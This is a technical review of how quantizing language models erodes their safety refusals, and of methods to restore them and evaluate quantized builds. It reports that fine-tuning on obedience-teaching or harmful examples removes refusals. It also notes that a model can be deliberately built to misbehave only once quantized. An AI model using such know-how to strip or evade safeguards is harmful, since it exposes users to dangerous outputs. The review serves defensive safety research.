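*Q-resafe* first measures how much safety several quantizers lose, then trains the quantized model to recover it. Three of the quantizers, AQLM, QLoRA and LLM-QAT (a form of quantization-aware training), adjust the model on a small dataset. The researchers compared three choices for this dataset: ordinary conversations, ten directly harmful examples, and ten "indirectly harmful" examples, which contain nothing toxic but teach the model to obey absolutely. The table shows attack success rates on AdvBench for 4-bit Llama-2-7B-Chat. The original model's rate was 0.3%.

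| Method | Ordinary conversations | Indirectly harmful | Directly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning at 16 bits | not reported | 68.2 | 50.0 |
| AQLM | 18.5 | 75.5 | 77.4 |
| LLM-QAT | 16.9 | 82.9 | 71.2 |
| QLoRA | 42.3 | 83.4 | 85.3 |

The first row shows that the harmful examples cause most of the damage even without quantization. Anyone who uses a quantizer that trains on data therefore has to check that data, just as they would for fine-tuning.

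QLoRA's 42.3% after training on ordinary conversations is a large loss, but it is hard to attribute to rounding. The rate was nearly the same with 8-bit weights, at 41.7%, and there is no 16-bit model trained on the same conversations for comparison. The prompts may also have differed. The researchers tested the trained models with a system prompt telling the model always to carry out instructions, but they describe testing the original model with prompts meant to produce safe answers.

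AWQ does no training, so *Q-resafe* tested it by changing how the model samples its answers. Under one such setting, the attack success rate was 42.4% for the 4-bit model and 25.1% for the original. These are the fair figures to compare, because the sampling change alone raised the original's rate from its usual 0.3%.

The patch itself works as follows:

1. Give the same prompts to the original model and the quantized one.
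2. Label the original's answer as preferred and the quantized model's answer as rejected.
3. Score the quantized weights by the size of weight × gradient, and select the top 60% as critical to safety.
4. Train an adapter on the pairs with DPO, limiting the changes to the selected weights.
5. Round the adapter's update to the quantized model's format and add it to the weights.

The software repeats the scoring every 1,000 steps. For a preferred answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂, the DPO loss is

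−log σ(β log[P(y₁)/P₀(y₁)] − β log[P(y₂)/P₀(y₂)])

P₀ is the probability under the quantized model before patching, P is the current probability, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

Nobody has to write safe answers or label pairs, and the prompts can be harmless. After one pass through ordinary conversations, the 4-bit model's attack success rate was 1.8%. Surprisingly, harmless prompts can restore refusals, possibly through subliminal learning, as with Masud and Shefa's number sequences. The original model's ordinary answers may carry some of its tendency to refuse.

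The preference pairs matter more than the selection of weights. Training on them with plain DPO also brought a QLoRA model's attack success rate down to 2.4%, the same as with *Q-resafe*. The selection mainly saved time, cutting GPU hours from 3.8 to 1.2. Selecting only 20% of the weights instead of 60% weakened the patch, with an attack success rate of 13.9% after ordinary conversations.

### Is patching too expensive?

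Wee and colleagues object that patching needs an extra dataset and round of training, and that it works only for mixed-precision models with rounded weights and unrounded activations. They prefer to protect safety during quantization, so that the usual workflow doesn't change.

*Q-resafe* works with ordinary prompts and generates the answers automatically, so the objection about data is weak. CAQ, however, needs the unaligned base model, which some developers never release. The training requires some extra compute, but not much for a model with 7 billion weights.

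The objection about precision is partly right. To protect AWQ models, *Q-resafe* skips DPO and keeps the critical weights at 16 bits, which uses much more memory than ordinary 4-bit AWQ. The trained patch instead rounds the update. The patched 4-bit Llama takes 3.5 gigabytes, compared with 2.8 for the QLoRA build and 12.6 for the original. The patch also reduced attack success from 19.2% to 5.2% under LLM.int8(), which rounds activations as well as weights. It has not been shown to work when weights and activations both have 4 bits, the setting CAQ was designed for.

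### Repairing fine-tuning damage during rounding

*Q-realign* uses quantization to restore safety that a model lost in fine-tuning. It starts from the observation that harmful and harmless prompts produce clearly different internal activity in an aligned model, and that fine-tuning blurs the difference.

For each layer of the aligned model, the method trains a probe, a linear classifier that separates the two kinds of prompt. The probe computes u·h + b, where h is the layer's activity averaged over the prompt, and the result is positive for harmful prompts. Training the probes takes about ten minutes on an ordinary processor, and they can be reused for every model fine-tuned from the same aligned model.

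*Q-realign* then quantizes the fine-tuned model layer by layer. It learns how to scale the values and where to clip large weights, using a different loss for each kind of prompt:

- for a harmless prompt, ‖Wh − Ŵĥ‖², the usual reconstruction error
- for a harmful prompt, λ log(1 + exp(−(u·ĥ + b)))

Here Ŵ and ĥ are the quantized weights and activity, and λ sets the strength of the second loss. If the fine-tuned model places a harmful prompt on the harmless side of the boundary, with a probe value of −1, the second loss is 1.31λ. Raising the probe value to +3 reduces the loss to 0.05λ. The method needs examples of harmful requests but doesn't need safe answers to them.

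The main tests used Llama-2-7B-Chat fine-tuned on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, with some of the data replaced by harmful examples. The table gives the percentage of answers to AdvBench requests that were harmful. PTST, a much simpler defence, leaves the safety prompt out during fine-tuning and adds it when people use the model.

| Harmful share of training data | Fine-tuned | PTST | *Q-realign*, 8-bit |
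|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.07 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| 5% | 40.38 | 11.53 | 7.88 |
| 10% | 44.23 | 15.00 | 8.65 |
| 20% | 50.96 | 19.61 | 10.97 |

*Q-realign* did best throughout, and average task accuracy fell only from 47.88 to 47.19. Ordinary 8-bit rounding seldom changes refusal rates this much, so most of the repair probably comes from the loss term for harmful prompts. When the training data was entirely harmless, there was little to repair, and PTST did almost as well with no extra computation.

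The repair was larger in two newer models. With 10% harmful data, the share of harmful answers fell from 67.11% to 4.02% in Gemma2-9B and from 60.38% to 5.78% in Qwen2.5-7B. Task accuracy fell by 2.3 and 1.5 points, respectively.

The method needs little memory and time because it handles one layer at a time. For a model with 7 billion weights, it needed 7.0 gigabytes of GPU memory, compared with 28.3 for the LoRA fine-tuning. It finished within 40 minutes on a single RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. The tests used 8 bits for weights and activations, so they don't show whether the procedure could repair a model while rounding it to 4 bits, where the rounding error is much larger.

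### Training refusals to withstand noise

A developer can also prepare the model before anyone quantizes it. *Aligned but Fragile* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) follows ordinary safety training with a short second stage that tests the model under random changes to its weights.

The second stage uses zeroth-order optimization, which estimates a gradient without calculating one. It adds a small random change βv to the weights θ, subtracts the same change, and compares the two losses:

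estimated gradient = [f(θ + βv) − f(θ − βv)] / 2β × v

On average, following this estimate minimizes the mean loss over nearby weights rather than the loss at one point. Suppose one version of a model has a safety loss of 0.10, which rises to an average of 0.90 under noise, and another has a loss of 0.15, which rises to 0.20. Ordinary training favours the first version, even though the second has a much lower average loss under noise.

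Liu and colleagues call the rise under noise the robustness gap, which is 0.80 in the first version and 0.05 in the second. They prove that if ordinary training has reached a point where the gradient is zero, one sufficiently small zeroth-order step reduces the expected gap, given some assumptions about how smoothly the loss varies. The technique is slow because its gradient estimate is noisy and the safe step size shrinks as the number of weights grows, so they use it only as a second stage.

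To save time, the method updates only the most sensitive layers. It scores a layer's sensitivity as the increase in safety loss when random noise affects that layer alone, plus a weighted term for the effect of quantizing it. The resulting ranking differs from the one given by *Q-resafe*'s weight × gradient score. A weight can be important for refusal even if small errors in other weights do more harm.

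Liu and colleagues report that a few of these steps make safety training more resistant to changes in weights and activations, with modest extra computation. The approach suits developers who release 16-bit models, because they usually can't control which quantizer others use.

However, resistance to random noise may not be enough to protect trained behaviour. In Kaya's experiments, random errors had little average effect on refusals, while the real rounding error shifted them in a particular direction. A flat safety loss protects the model's answers to the prompts used in safety training, but the same rounding error could still shift its answers in one direction on unfamiliar prompts, such as new jailbreaks.

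### Comparing costs and gains

The safety figures below come from different tests and models, so they can be used to compare each method with its own baseline but not to rank the methods.

| Method | Extra data | Other models needed | Reported cost | Safety without and with the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAQ | none | aligned and base models | 4-bit weights and activations | SafetyBench, 57.5 to 60.1 |
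| Critical weight protection | harmful requests, stereotypes and general text | none | 11.2 bits per weight | HEx-PHI attacks, 9.0% to 7.3% |
| *Q-resafe* | prompts, which can be harmless | original model | 1.2 GPU hours; 3.5 GB file | AdvBench attacks, 42.2% to 1.8% |
| *Q-realign* | harmful and harmless prompts | aligned model, to train the probes | 40 minutes; 8-bit weights and activations | AdvBench harmful answers, 44.2% to 8.7% |

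The two largest gains came from models that had lost a great deal of safety in training. Protection had less to recover where quantization alone had done little damage. Ordinary AWQ, for instance, did not raise Llama's attack success rate on HEx-PHI, which was 9.7% for the original model and 9.0% for the AWQ build. Adding protection lowered the rate further to 7.3%, a difference of five requests out of 300.

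### Do the gains hold on other tests?

Critical weight protection has the broadest evidence, because its safety scores are computed on AdvBench and it was tested on four other benchmarks. The gains mostly carried over to those benchmarks, but on HEx-PHI the protected Gemma had a slightly higher attack success rate than Gemma quantized with ordinary AWQ (9.3% against 8.7%).

The choice of test can also change which method looks better. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* compared its own method of selecting weights with the one from *Q-resafe*, keeping 20% of Llama's weights at 16 bits with both. Its own method gave a lower attack success rate on HEx-PHI (6.7% against 9.3%), but the *Q-resafe* method did better on the 939 requests in Do-Not-Answer (3.4% against 4.8%).

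AdvBench tests models on unfamiliar material when *Q-resafe* trains them on ordinary conversations, but not when it trains them on its harmful datasets, whose examples come from AdvBench. AdvBench's requests are also direct and easy to refuse, so a model that scores well may still be more vulnerable to jailbreaks than before.

The largest gap in the studies' testing is over-refusal. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on AdvBench. The studies rule out that extreme by also testing general ability. On AlpacaEval, for example, the protected Llama won 74.4% of comparisons with an older model's answers, up from 66.8% for the 16-bit original. But AlpacaEval and similar tests mostly contain ordinary requests, not the harmless but dangerous-sounding ones that reveal over-refusal.

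Two of the methods give particular reason to check for over-refusal. CAQ's loss can keep falling after the quantized model has become more likely to refuse than the original. *Q-realign* moves harmful prompts further from harmless ones, and harmless prompts with alarming words could move with the harmful ones unless the harmless examples include similar wording.

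## Should quantization be part of post-training?

Developers usually finish behavioural fine-tuning before a model's weights are quantized. They can instead train further after quantization, or quantize the weights throughout behavioural training. Both methods recover part of the accuracy lost to quantization, and they help most in formats where simple rounding greatly reduces accuracy. It is much less clear that they preserve refusals, because developers mostly report capability scores.

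The three possible orders are:

1. **Fine-tune, then round.** This is cheap and works on any finished model, but nothing in training prepares the weights for rounding.
2. **Fine-tune, round, then train again.** The last stage adjusts the weights to make up for the rounding errors.
3. **Fine-tune with rounding in place.** Every forward pass uses rounded weights, so the loss measures the behaviour of the low-bit model from the start.

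The first order lets a developer offer many formats. *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026), for example, lists instruction-tuned models in FP8, NVFP4 and integer formats of 3, 4 and 6 bits. The other two orders prepare a model for one format.

### The straight-through gradient

Rounding blocks the ordinary gradient, so training relies on the straight-through estimator, which uses the gradient at the rounded weight instead:

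∂L/∂w ≈ ∂L/∂ŵ

where w is the high-precision master weight and ŵ is its rounded value.

Suppose the rounding step is 0.01, the loss is (ŵ − 0.024)², and w starts at 0.0234. The model uses the rounded weight ŵ = 0.02, where the gradient is 2 × (0.02 − 0.024) = −0.008. With a learning rate of 0.025, each training step raises w by 0.0002. After nine steps w is 0.0252, and ŵ jumps to 0.03. The gradient is now 0.012, so the next step lowers w to 0.0249 and ŵ returns to 0.02.

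From then on, the rounded weight keeps flipping between 0.02 and 0.03. Song and colleagues describe this kind of oscillation as a cause of unstable training at very low bit widths. Most weights in a real network can still reach useful values because neighbouring weights adjust to the rounding at the same time.

The estimator also updates w using the gradient computed at ŵ. In *QUASAR*, Counathe, Athiwaratkun and colleagues (2026) argue that this mismatch leaves quantization-aware training with a higher final loss than full-precision training. Their method reduces the mismatch by choosing a new grid at every step. It tries several ranges for each group of weights and keeps the one with the smallest error, counting errors more heavily in weights that have had large gradients. This adds 1.4% to the time per step.

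### Distillation from the original model

The second order needs a loss for its recovery stage. Ordinary quantization-aware training (QAT) reuses the fine-tuning loss, which rewards the model for predicting the answers in a dataset. Xin, Priyadarshi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery*, a report from NVIDIA, use the original model's predictions as the target. The finished 16-bit model is the teacher, and its own 4-bit copy is the student. At each position in a text, the loss is

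L = Σ p_teacher(y) log [p_teacher(y) / p_student(y)]

summed over every token y in the vocabulary. This is the KL divergence, and it reaches zero when the student gives every token the same probability as the teacher does. The method is called quantization-aware distillation, or QAD.

Xin and colleagues compared the two losses on Llama Nemotron Super, a model with 49 billion weights, using about 0.3 billion tokens of its fine-tuning data.

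| Version | KL divergence from the original | Loss on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 16-bit | 0 | 0.408 |
| QAT, 4-bit | 0.311 | 0.408 |
| QAD, 4-bit | 0.004 | 0.416 |

After quantization-aware training (QAT), the model's predictions were far from the original's, even though it appeared to have recovered completely when measured by the usual loss. Xin and colleagues describe QAT as in effect another stage of post-training. This shift in predictions could also affect refusals, which is consistent with the lower safety of the further-trained models in Kharinaev and colleagues' audit.

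### Models with a long training history

A modern chat model may go through supervised fine-tuning, several rounds of reinforcement learning and checkpoint merging. Repeating these steps with quantized weights is difficult, and people who download an open model often lack the training data. The practical alternative is one short recovery stage on whatever data is available.

For a model shaped by reinforcement learning, quantization-aware training (QAT) usually uses the supervised data from before that stage, because reinforcement learning datasets often contain only prompts. This teaches the model to imitate the older answers, which can undo what it learned later. Quantization-aware distillation (QAD) uses the same text only as input and trains the quantized model to match the behaviour of the finished model.

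The table shows the results in NVFP4. AceReason is a 7-billion-parameter model that learned mathematics and programming largely through reinforcement learning, while the other two models relied more on supervised fine-tuning.

| Version | Super 49B, AIME 2025 | Nano 9B, AIME 2025 | AceReason 7B, AIME 2025 | Super 49B, IFEval | Nano 9B, IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 16-bit | 46.0 | 71.1 | 63.5 | 87.5 | 90.3 |
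| Rounded only | 32.3 | 69.8 | 58.7 | 86.9 | 89.8 |
| QAT | 41.5 | 67.1 | 46.1 | 87.2 | 86.2 |
| QAD | 45.6 | 71.5 | 62.0 | 87.8 | 89.3 |

QAT lowered AceReason's score by 12.6 points compared with rounding alone, while QAD recovered most of the loss. Nemotron 3 Nano, another model with extensive reinforcement learning, showed the same pattern on graduate-level science questions. It scored 73.0 at 16 bits, 71.6 after rounding, 66.0 after QAT and 72.7 after QAD. On a model with a single supervised stage, QAT did about as well as QAD, which supports the explanation that training history causes the difference.

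IFEval, the instruction-following test, comes closest to measuring trained behaviour. Rounding alone barely changed scores on it, so QAD had little to recover, and on Nano QAD scored half a point below plain rounding. Small gains on other benchmarks also need caution, because Xin and colleagues gave QAD an advantage that the untrained copy did not have: they took the ten checkpoints with the lowest validation loss and kept the one with the best benchmark average.

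### Training on random tokens

QAD depends surprisingly little on its training text. Xin and colleagues trained copies of AceReason on five kinds of text, with the same amount of each. The averages below cover LiveCodeBench and two years of AIME.

| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| None, rounded only | 60.0 |
| Random tokens | 60.1 |
| Text the original wrote from a single start token | 61.1 |
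| The original's correct answers to reinforcement learning prompts | 61.5 |
| All its answers to those prompts | 61.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning data | 62.3 |
| Original model, 16-bit | 63.6 |

Training on random tokens recovered almost nothing, but it did no damage either. Ordinary training on meaningless text would ruin a model, because the loss would push it to predict that text. In QAD, the student learns to match the teacher's outputs on the text, so even nonsense doesn't push it away from what it has already learned.

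Recovery also carried over between subjects. Training AceReason only on code brought its AIME 2025 score to 62.0, the same as training it on both mathematics and code.

Refusals might therefore survive QAD on ordinary text, and the *Q-resafe* patch has restored refusals using harmless prompts and the original model's answers. But Wee and colleagues, who adjusted the rounding without retraining the weights, found that a KL loss on ordinary text improved safety scores only slightly. Adding harmful prompts to the distillation text would be an easy precaution, since the teacher supplies the refusals.

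### When recovery training is worth its cost

At 4 bits, a good quantizer can leave little lost accuracy for training to recover. Counathe and colleagues applied several quantization methods to Qwen3-4B-Thinking, rounding only the weights. Two of the quantized versions were trained, both by distillation from the original model, which averaged 68.4 on eight tests of reasoning, coding and long texts.

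| Method | 4-bit | 3-bit | 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTQ, no further training | 65.7 | 54.1 | 1.8 |
| Standard training through rounding | 65.2 | 55.0 | 20.5 |
| QUASAR | 66.1 | 59.5 | 34.8 |

Training made a large difference at 2 bits, although even the best copy scored only half as high as the original. At 4 bits, the three methods scored within a point of each other.

The gains at 4 bits are larger when activations are rounded too. *QATFACTORY* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents open software for training models in the exact formats that serving programs use. At 16 bits, Qwen3.5-9B averaged 71.7 on eight tests. In NVFP4, the best copy quantized without further training scored 65.4, and the QAD copy scored 68.9. In MXFP4, which has coarser scales, the scores were 56.4 and 66.0.

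Using exactly the same rounding in training as in serving was not always best. MXFP4 and NVFP4 both round activations when the model runs, but only MXFP4 clearly gained from also rounding them during training, which raised its average from 57.8 to 66.0. With NVFP4, rounding only the weights during training worked as well or better. Xu and colleagues suggest that NVFP4's activation errors are so small that simulating them mostly adds noise to the gradient.

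The recovery stage needs much less GPU memory with low-rank adaptation. The frozen base model can act as the teacher. The student is the same base with an adapter added to its weights, and the sum is then rounded. For Qwen3.5-9B, a rank-16 adapter cut GPU memory from 167 to 57 GiB. Its average score was 67.8, compared with 68.9 for full training, and raising the rank to 256 didn't help.

That gap comes entirely from LiveCodeBench, where full training scored 83.0 and the adapter 73.0. Their averages on the other seven tests differ by less than 0.2 points. The adapter's predictions were also slightly further from the original model's. Rounding errors affect nearly every weight, in a pattern that is unlikely to be low-rank, so an adapter may be less suited to correcting them than to adding a simple behaviour.

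### Reinforcement learning with rounded weights

The third order has a practical attraction in reinforcement learning. Writing the attempts takes most of the time, and low-bit weights speed up writing. In quantization-aware reinforcement learning, each step works as follows:

1. A serving program loads the 4-bit model and writes several answers to each problem.
2. A checker gives each answer a reward.
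3. A training program computes the update with simulated rounding and applies it to high-precision master weights.
4. It rounds the new weights and sends them to the serving program.

Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics problems for 1,024 steps, with 16 answers per problem. The last column is the average over five tests, including the three shown.

| Training and final format | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AIME 2025 | Mean |
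|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning, BF16 | 35.4 | 43.5 | 1.7 | 21.0 |
| BF16 training, BF16 model | 82.5 | 91.9 | 17.1 | 52.1 |
| BF16 training, then rounding to NVFP4 | 76.3 | 85.6 | 13.8 | 48.1 |
| NVFP4 training, NVFP4 model | 80.4 | 87.9 | 16.7 | 50.8 |

Rounding after training lowered the score by 4.0 points, and training with rounding in place avoided 2.7 points of that drop. It was also 1.23 times as fast, taking 34.0 seconds per step instead of 41.8. The speed-up requires recent GPUs that can calculate directly in 4 bits.

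The comparison uses round-to-nearest, the simplest quantizer, as its baseline. It shows that training with rounding can beat rounding afterwards, but it doesn't show that training with rounding beats BF16 reinforcement learning followed by QAD. Running both methods on the same model with the same computing budget would show which is better.

The rewards also covered only mathematics, so, like harmless fine-tuning data, they would not directly train a chat model to keep refusing harmful requests. Developers who want training to adapt refusals to the low-bit format need to include refusals in the reward or in another loss.

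### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

Policy-gradient methods assume that the model being trained generated the answers used to update it. Quantizing only the model that generates the answers breaks this assumption, because the 4-bit and 16-bit models assign different probabilities to the same text. Small differences compound over long answers. If the 16-bit model gave every token 1% less probability than the 4-bit model did, it would give a 1,000-token answer only 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1/23,000, of the 4-bit model's probability. In practice the differences partly cancel, but the update can still use answers that the 16-bit model would rarely write.

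LMSYS's *Squeezing 1TB Model Rollout into a Single H200* (2026) measured the gap between the sampler and the trainer as the absolute difference between their log-probabilities. The gap fluctuated and grew during training when only the sampler used 4-bit rounding, but stayed close to that of ordinary BF16 training when both did.

Rounding only in the trainer also widened the gap, even though the sampler was then more precise. The weights had adapted to compensate for rounding errors, and when the sampler ran without those errors, the compensation introduced errors of its own. A model trained for one 4-bit format may likewise behave differently after release if someone runs its master weights at 16 bits or rounds them to another format.

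LMSYS tested the method on Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2 Thinking, and the models' rewards and mathematics scores rose much as they did in BF16 training. The GPUs could not calculate directly in 4 bits, so the main benefit was lower memory use. Kimi fitted on one machine instead of two, which avoided slow communication between machines. Simulated rounding slowed the training program and cancelled part of the gain.

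### What developers do

Two well-known open models were post-trained with most of their weights rounded to MXFP4, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Both are mixture-of-experts models, which split many of their layers into blocks called experts and use only a few experts for each token. The experts hold more than 90% of the weights, so rounding them alone reduces the larger model, with 117 billion weights, to 60.8 GiB, which fits on a single 80-gigabyte GPU.

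Moonshot AI's *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking* describes the same choice with 4-bit integers, again for the experts only. The company's reason was that reasoning models write very long answers and often perform substantially worse when quantized. It reports that generation became roughly twice as fast.

Google released its Gemma 4 QAT models about two months after the original Gemma 4. Android Authority's *The latest Gemma 4 models use a training trick* (2026) dates the release to June. According to Google's *Gemma 4 QAT models*, every size comes in Q4_0, a common 4-bit format for llama.cpp, and the two smallest also come in a format for phones. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes the phone format as a mixture of 2- and 4-bit weights with 8-bit activations.

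Two reports favour learning the task at high precision first. NVIDIA's *Fine-Tuning gpt-oss for Accuracy and Performance with Quantization Aware Training* recommends converting the model to BF16, fine-tuning it, and then training through MXFP4 rounding at a low learning rate. Going straight to quantization-aware training gave lower accuracy. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) describes a model that turns text and images into lists of numbers for search. Its developers stopped applying quantization-aware training directly during fine-tuning, which narrowed the gap between the rounded and unrounded versions on some tests.

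This does not show that gpt-oss or Kimi used the wrong order. A company running a large reinforcement learning programme can save time by sampling at low precision, while someone adapting a finished model with a small dataset gains much less.

*MobileLLM-Pro Technical Report* (Huber, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a small Meta model for phones whose last phase of pretraining was quantization-aware training. This phase used 80 billion tokens, about 5% of the full-precision budget, with the unrounded model as the teacher. The weights shrank from 2.2 gigabytes to 590 megabytes in the version for ordinary processors. But instruction tuning, which ended with safety training, started from the full-precision base model, not the 4-bit one.

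### What the reports measure

The comparison of precisions for MobileLLM-Pro used the base model, whose average score on eleven benchmarks fell from 61.81 to 61.08 when it was quantized for CPUs. The base model had not yet had safety training, so the result doesn't show how a 4-bit assistant would handle refusals.

Moonshot AI ran all of Kimi's benchmarks, which cover reasoning, coding and searching with tools, at 4 bits, so the scores apply to the model people download. The company's model card, *Kimi K2 Thinking*, calls the speed-up lossless, but the company published the scores without 16-bit results that would show how much rounding reduced them.

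gpt-oss has the most direct evidence on refusals. OpenAI states that it ran all evaluations with the same MXFP4 quantization as in the release. NVIDIA's *GPT OSS 20B Overview* lists the results for disallowed requests in eight categories, such as hateful content and advice on violent crime. The larger model avoided complying with 96.7% to 100% of them, and the smaller one with 94.7% to 100%. These figures show how the low-bit models behave, though not whether a 16-bit version would have refused more.

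NVIDIA's fine-tuning guide reports a rare test of trained behaviour after recovery. NVIDIA trained gpt-oss-20b on the FalseReject dataset to stop it from refusing harmless requests that look dangerous. The pass rate rose from 30% to 98% after fine-tuning and quantization-aware training, so the 4-bit model had the new behaviour. But a model that never refused anything would also pass, and the guide gives no results for harmful requests.

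Google reports that quantization-aware training (QAT) gives Gemma higher overall quality than post-training quantization does. Counathe and colleagues compared Google's QAT release of Gemma-4 E4B with other Q4_0 copies of the model. At 16 bits, this small model averaged 38.1 on ten capability tests. The "imatrix" copy was made without further training, using calibration text to determine which weights to round most carefully.

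| Q4_0 copy | KL divergence from the original | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Google's QAT release | 0.088 | 35.6 |
| Calibrated rounding (imatrix) | 0.067 | 35.2 |
| QUASAR | 0.044 | 35.6 |

Google's copy scored slightly higher than the calibrated one, but its predictions were further from the original's. QUASAR's lower divergence is partly expected, because its training directly minimized divergence. None of the ten tests measures refusal, so the copy with the better capability score could still have changed more in its refusals.

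## Which copy of a model should be tested before release?

A developer may safety-test a 16-bit model and also release an official 4-bit build. Volunteers then publish more builds, and hosting companies serve the model at whatever precision suits their hardware. These copies usually share a name, so users may judge their copy by test results from a version few of them use.

Testing every copy in full would take too long, so a workable compromise is to test the most widely used copy in full and compare the others with the 16-bit original on several hundred prompts.

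### The case for testing each build

In an August 2026 article for Tech Policy Press, Emilio Ferrara argues that an evaluation is valid only for the copy of the model the evaluator tested. Laws increasingly rely on documented evaluations, so Ferrara wants each evaluation to record that copy's precision and configuration. Ferrara also wants tests to include open-ended answers in several languages, because short tests can miss stereotypes that a model produces unprompted.

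Ferrara's measurements don't establish that quantization made stereotypes more common, so they support open-ended testing better than they support testing each build. Kadadekar's audit gives better evidence for testing each build, because its AWQ and GPTQ builds wrote well but refused far less often. Kaya found nothing that predicts which 4-bit builds will shift, and therefore advises testing each one against its original.

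People can also deliberately build a model that behaves well at full precision and badly once quantized.

### What an evaluation should record

A label such as "4-bit" isn't enough to identify a build. For *QuantiBias*, Ferrara calculated the average bits per weight by dividing the size of the stored weights by their number. A "4-bit" build of Qwen3.6-27B used 5.2 bits per weight, and a "2-bit" build used 2.8, because both kept some parts at higher precision. Overall, the labels overstated the degree of quantization by 11% to 40%. The Tech Policy Press article says that labels understate compression by a factor of 3 to 14. This appears to be a mistake, since the paper gives that range for how much quantization typically shrinks the weights.

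Test results also depend on the serving software. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) cites a study by Pape and colleagues that changed only the program running the model, keeping the weights, prompts and hardware fixed. One reasoning model's accuracy on GSM8K varied by 16.6 percentage points across five programs. Jailbreak success varied by 8.9 points, not much less than the 10.3-point fall in compliance that Kaya's judge recorded for a 4-bit build of Llama.

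Test settings can matter even more. When Verma raised the limit on answer length from 8 to 1,024 tokens, Qwen3-8B's GSM8K score rose from 0.08% to 93.18%, because the lower limit had cut off every answer.

A useful record would therefore include:

- the exact file and its measured bits per weight
- the serving program and its version
- the precision of the activations and the key-value cache
- the chat template and system prompt
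- the sampling settings and the limit on answer length

### The case against testing everything

Kurt made 13 builds of one 8-billion-weight model. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations of the gravest risks. At 20 days each, one team would need 260 business days, about a working year, to evaluate all 13 builds from scratch.

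A basic refusal test takes much less work than expert testing. Kurt's 4-bit build generated 5.12 tokens per second on a server without a GPU, so 1,000 replies of 128 tokens would take about seven hours, plus the time to judge them. The work involved is a good reason not to repeat expert testing for every build, but a simple comparison takes too little work to justify skipping it.

An 8-bit build probably doesn't need a full evaluation, but it should still be compared quickly with the original. None of Kaya's 8-bit builds changed a rate significantly after correction for multiple tests, and Kaya recommends 8 bits wherever memory allows. But this evidence covers three small models with 8-bit weights. Qwen2.5-7B refused less often with an FP8 key-value cache, and one of Abbas and colleagues' 8-bit models, which also had rounded activations, refused harmful requests noticeably more often than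 the original.

### Comparing a build with its original

A cheaper procedure, based largely on Kaya's method, has five steps:

1. Check that the build loads and writes sensible text.
2. Give the same prompts to the 16-bit original, an 8-bit copy and the new build, using the same program and settings.
3. Label the replies without knowing which version wrote them.
4. Count how many labels changed in each direction, and compare the net shift with that of the 8-bit copy.
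5. Send the build for full safety testing if its behaviour shifted or the result is too uncertain.

The opening check is worthwhile because some published builds don't work at all. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) investigates this problem in public model registries. Kaya excluded one of their own GPTQ builds because it was so bad at predicting text. A build that passes this check may still refuse less often than the original model.

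Using the same prompts for every version makes the comparison more precise. In Kaya's jailbreak test of 4-bit Llama, where 67 of 400 labels changed, the standard error of the net shift was √67/400, or about 2.0 percentage points. Testing each version on a different set of 400 prompts would raise the standard error to about 3.4 points. Each set would need nearly three times as many prompts to match the precision of using the same prompts.

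Small tests can still give misleading results. If 18% of labels change, the 95% margin of error is about 6.8 points with 150 prompts and 3.4 points with 600. Kaya saw this when checking that a 16-bit model with the rounding error added behaved like the real 4-bit build. On the first 150 prompts, the two models' shifts differed by 4.0 points, with an interval from −9.3 to +1.3. On all 562 prompts, the difference was 1.4 points.

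The lack of a significant shift doesn't show that a build is safe, because the test may have been too small to detect one. Kaya treats two versions as equivalent only if the entire 90% interval for the shift lies within 5 points of zero. An evaluator could set a stricter limit for the most dangerous requests.

The prompts should include direct harmful requests, jailbreaks, harmless requests that sound dangerous, and open-ended questions, in the languages users speak. Kadadekar's screen, which is based on how refusals begin, might help decide which builds to examine first, but it hasn't been tested on new models.

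### European rules

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, usually the company that develops it and puts it on the market. Providers must document how they tested the model, although many open models are exempt. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and providers of such models must also evaluate and reduce that risk.

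The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat everything a provider does to a model after pretraining begins, explicitly including quantization, as part of the same model's lifecycle. An official 4-bit build is therefore not legally a new model, but the provider must keep any required documentation up to date and, for a model with systemic risk, continue to assess the risks throughout the lifecycle.

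When someone else quantizes the model, however, the Commission considers that person a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained on 36 trillion tokens, the threshold would be about 12 trillion tokens, or 40,000 times the roughly 0.3 billion that NVIDIA used in recovery training for a 4-bit model. Simple rounding needs far less compute than recovery training, so volunteers and hosts who quantize a model will almost never reach the threshold.

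However, the amount of compute used to modify a model is a poor predictor of how much safety it loses. In *Skin-Deep*, LoRA training on 25 harmless examples removed nearly all refusals from seven models. The guidelines are also not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. A company that builds a product on a quantized model may have separate duties as the provider of an AI system.

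The code of practice is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply with the Act. Its chapter on safety and security, which covers only models with systemic risk, doesn't mention quantization, but several commitments could apply to quantized builds:

- Risk assessment generally covers all versions that contribute to the systemic risk, including widely used ones.
- Providers describe each version on the market and any differences in its risks and safeguards.
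- Evaluations match the way people are expected to use the model.
- If a deliberate change materially undermines the case that the risks are acceptable, the provider reassesses the model before releasing the change.

A weakness of the last commitment is that a provider who never tests its 4-bit build may have no reason to think the safety case has changed.

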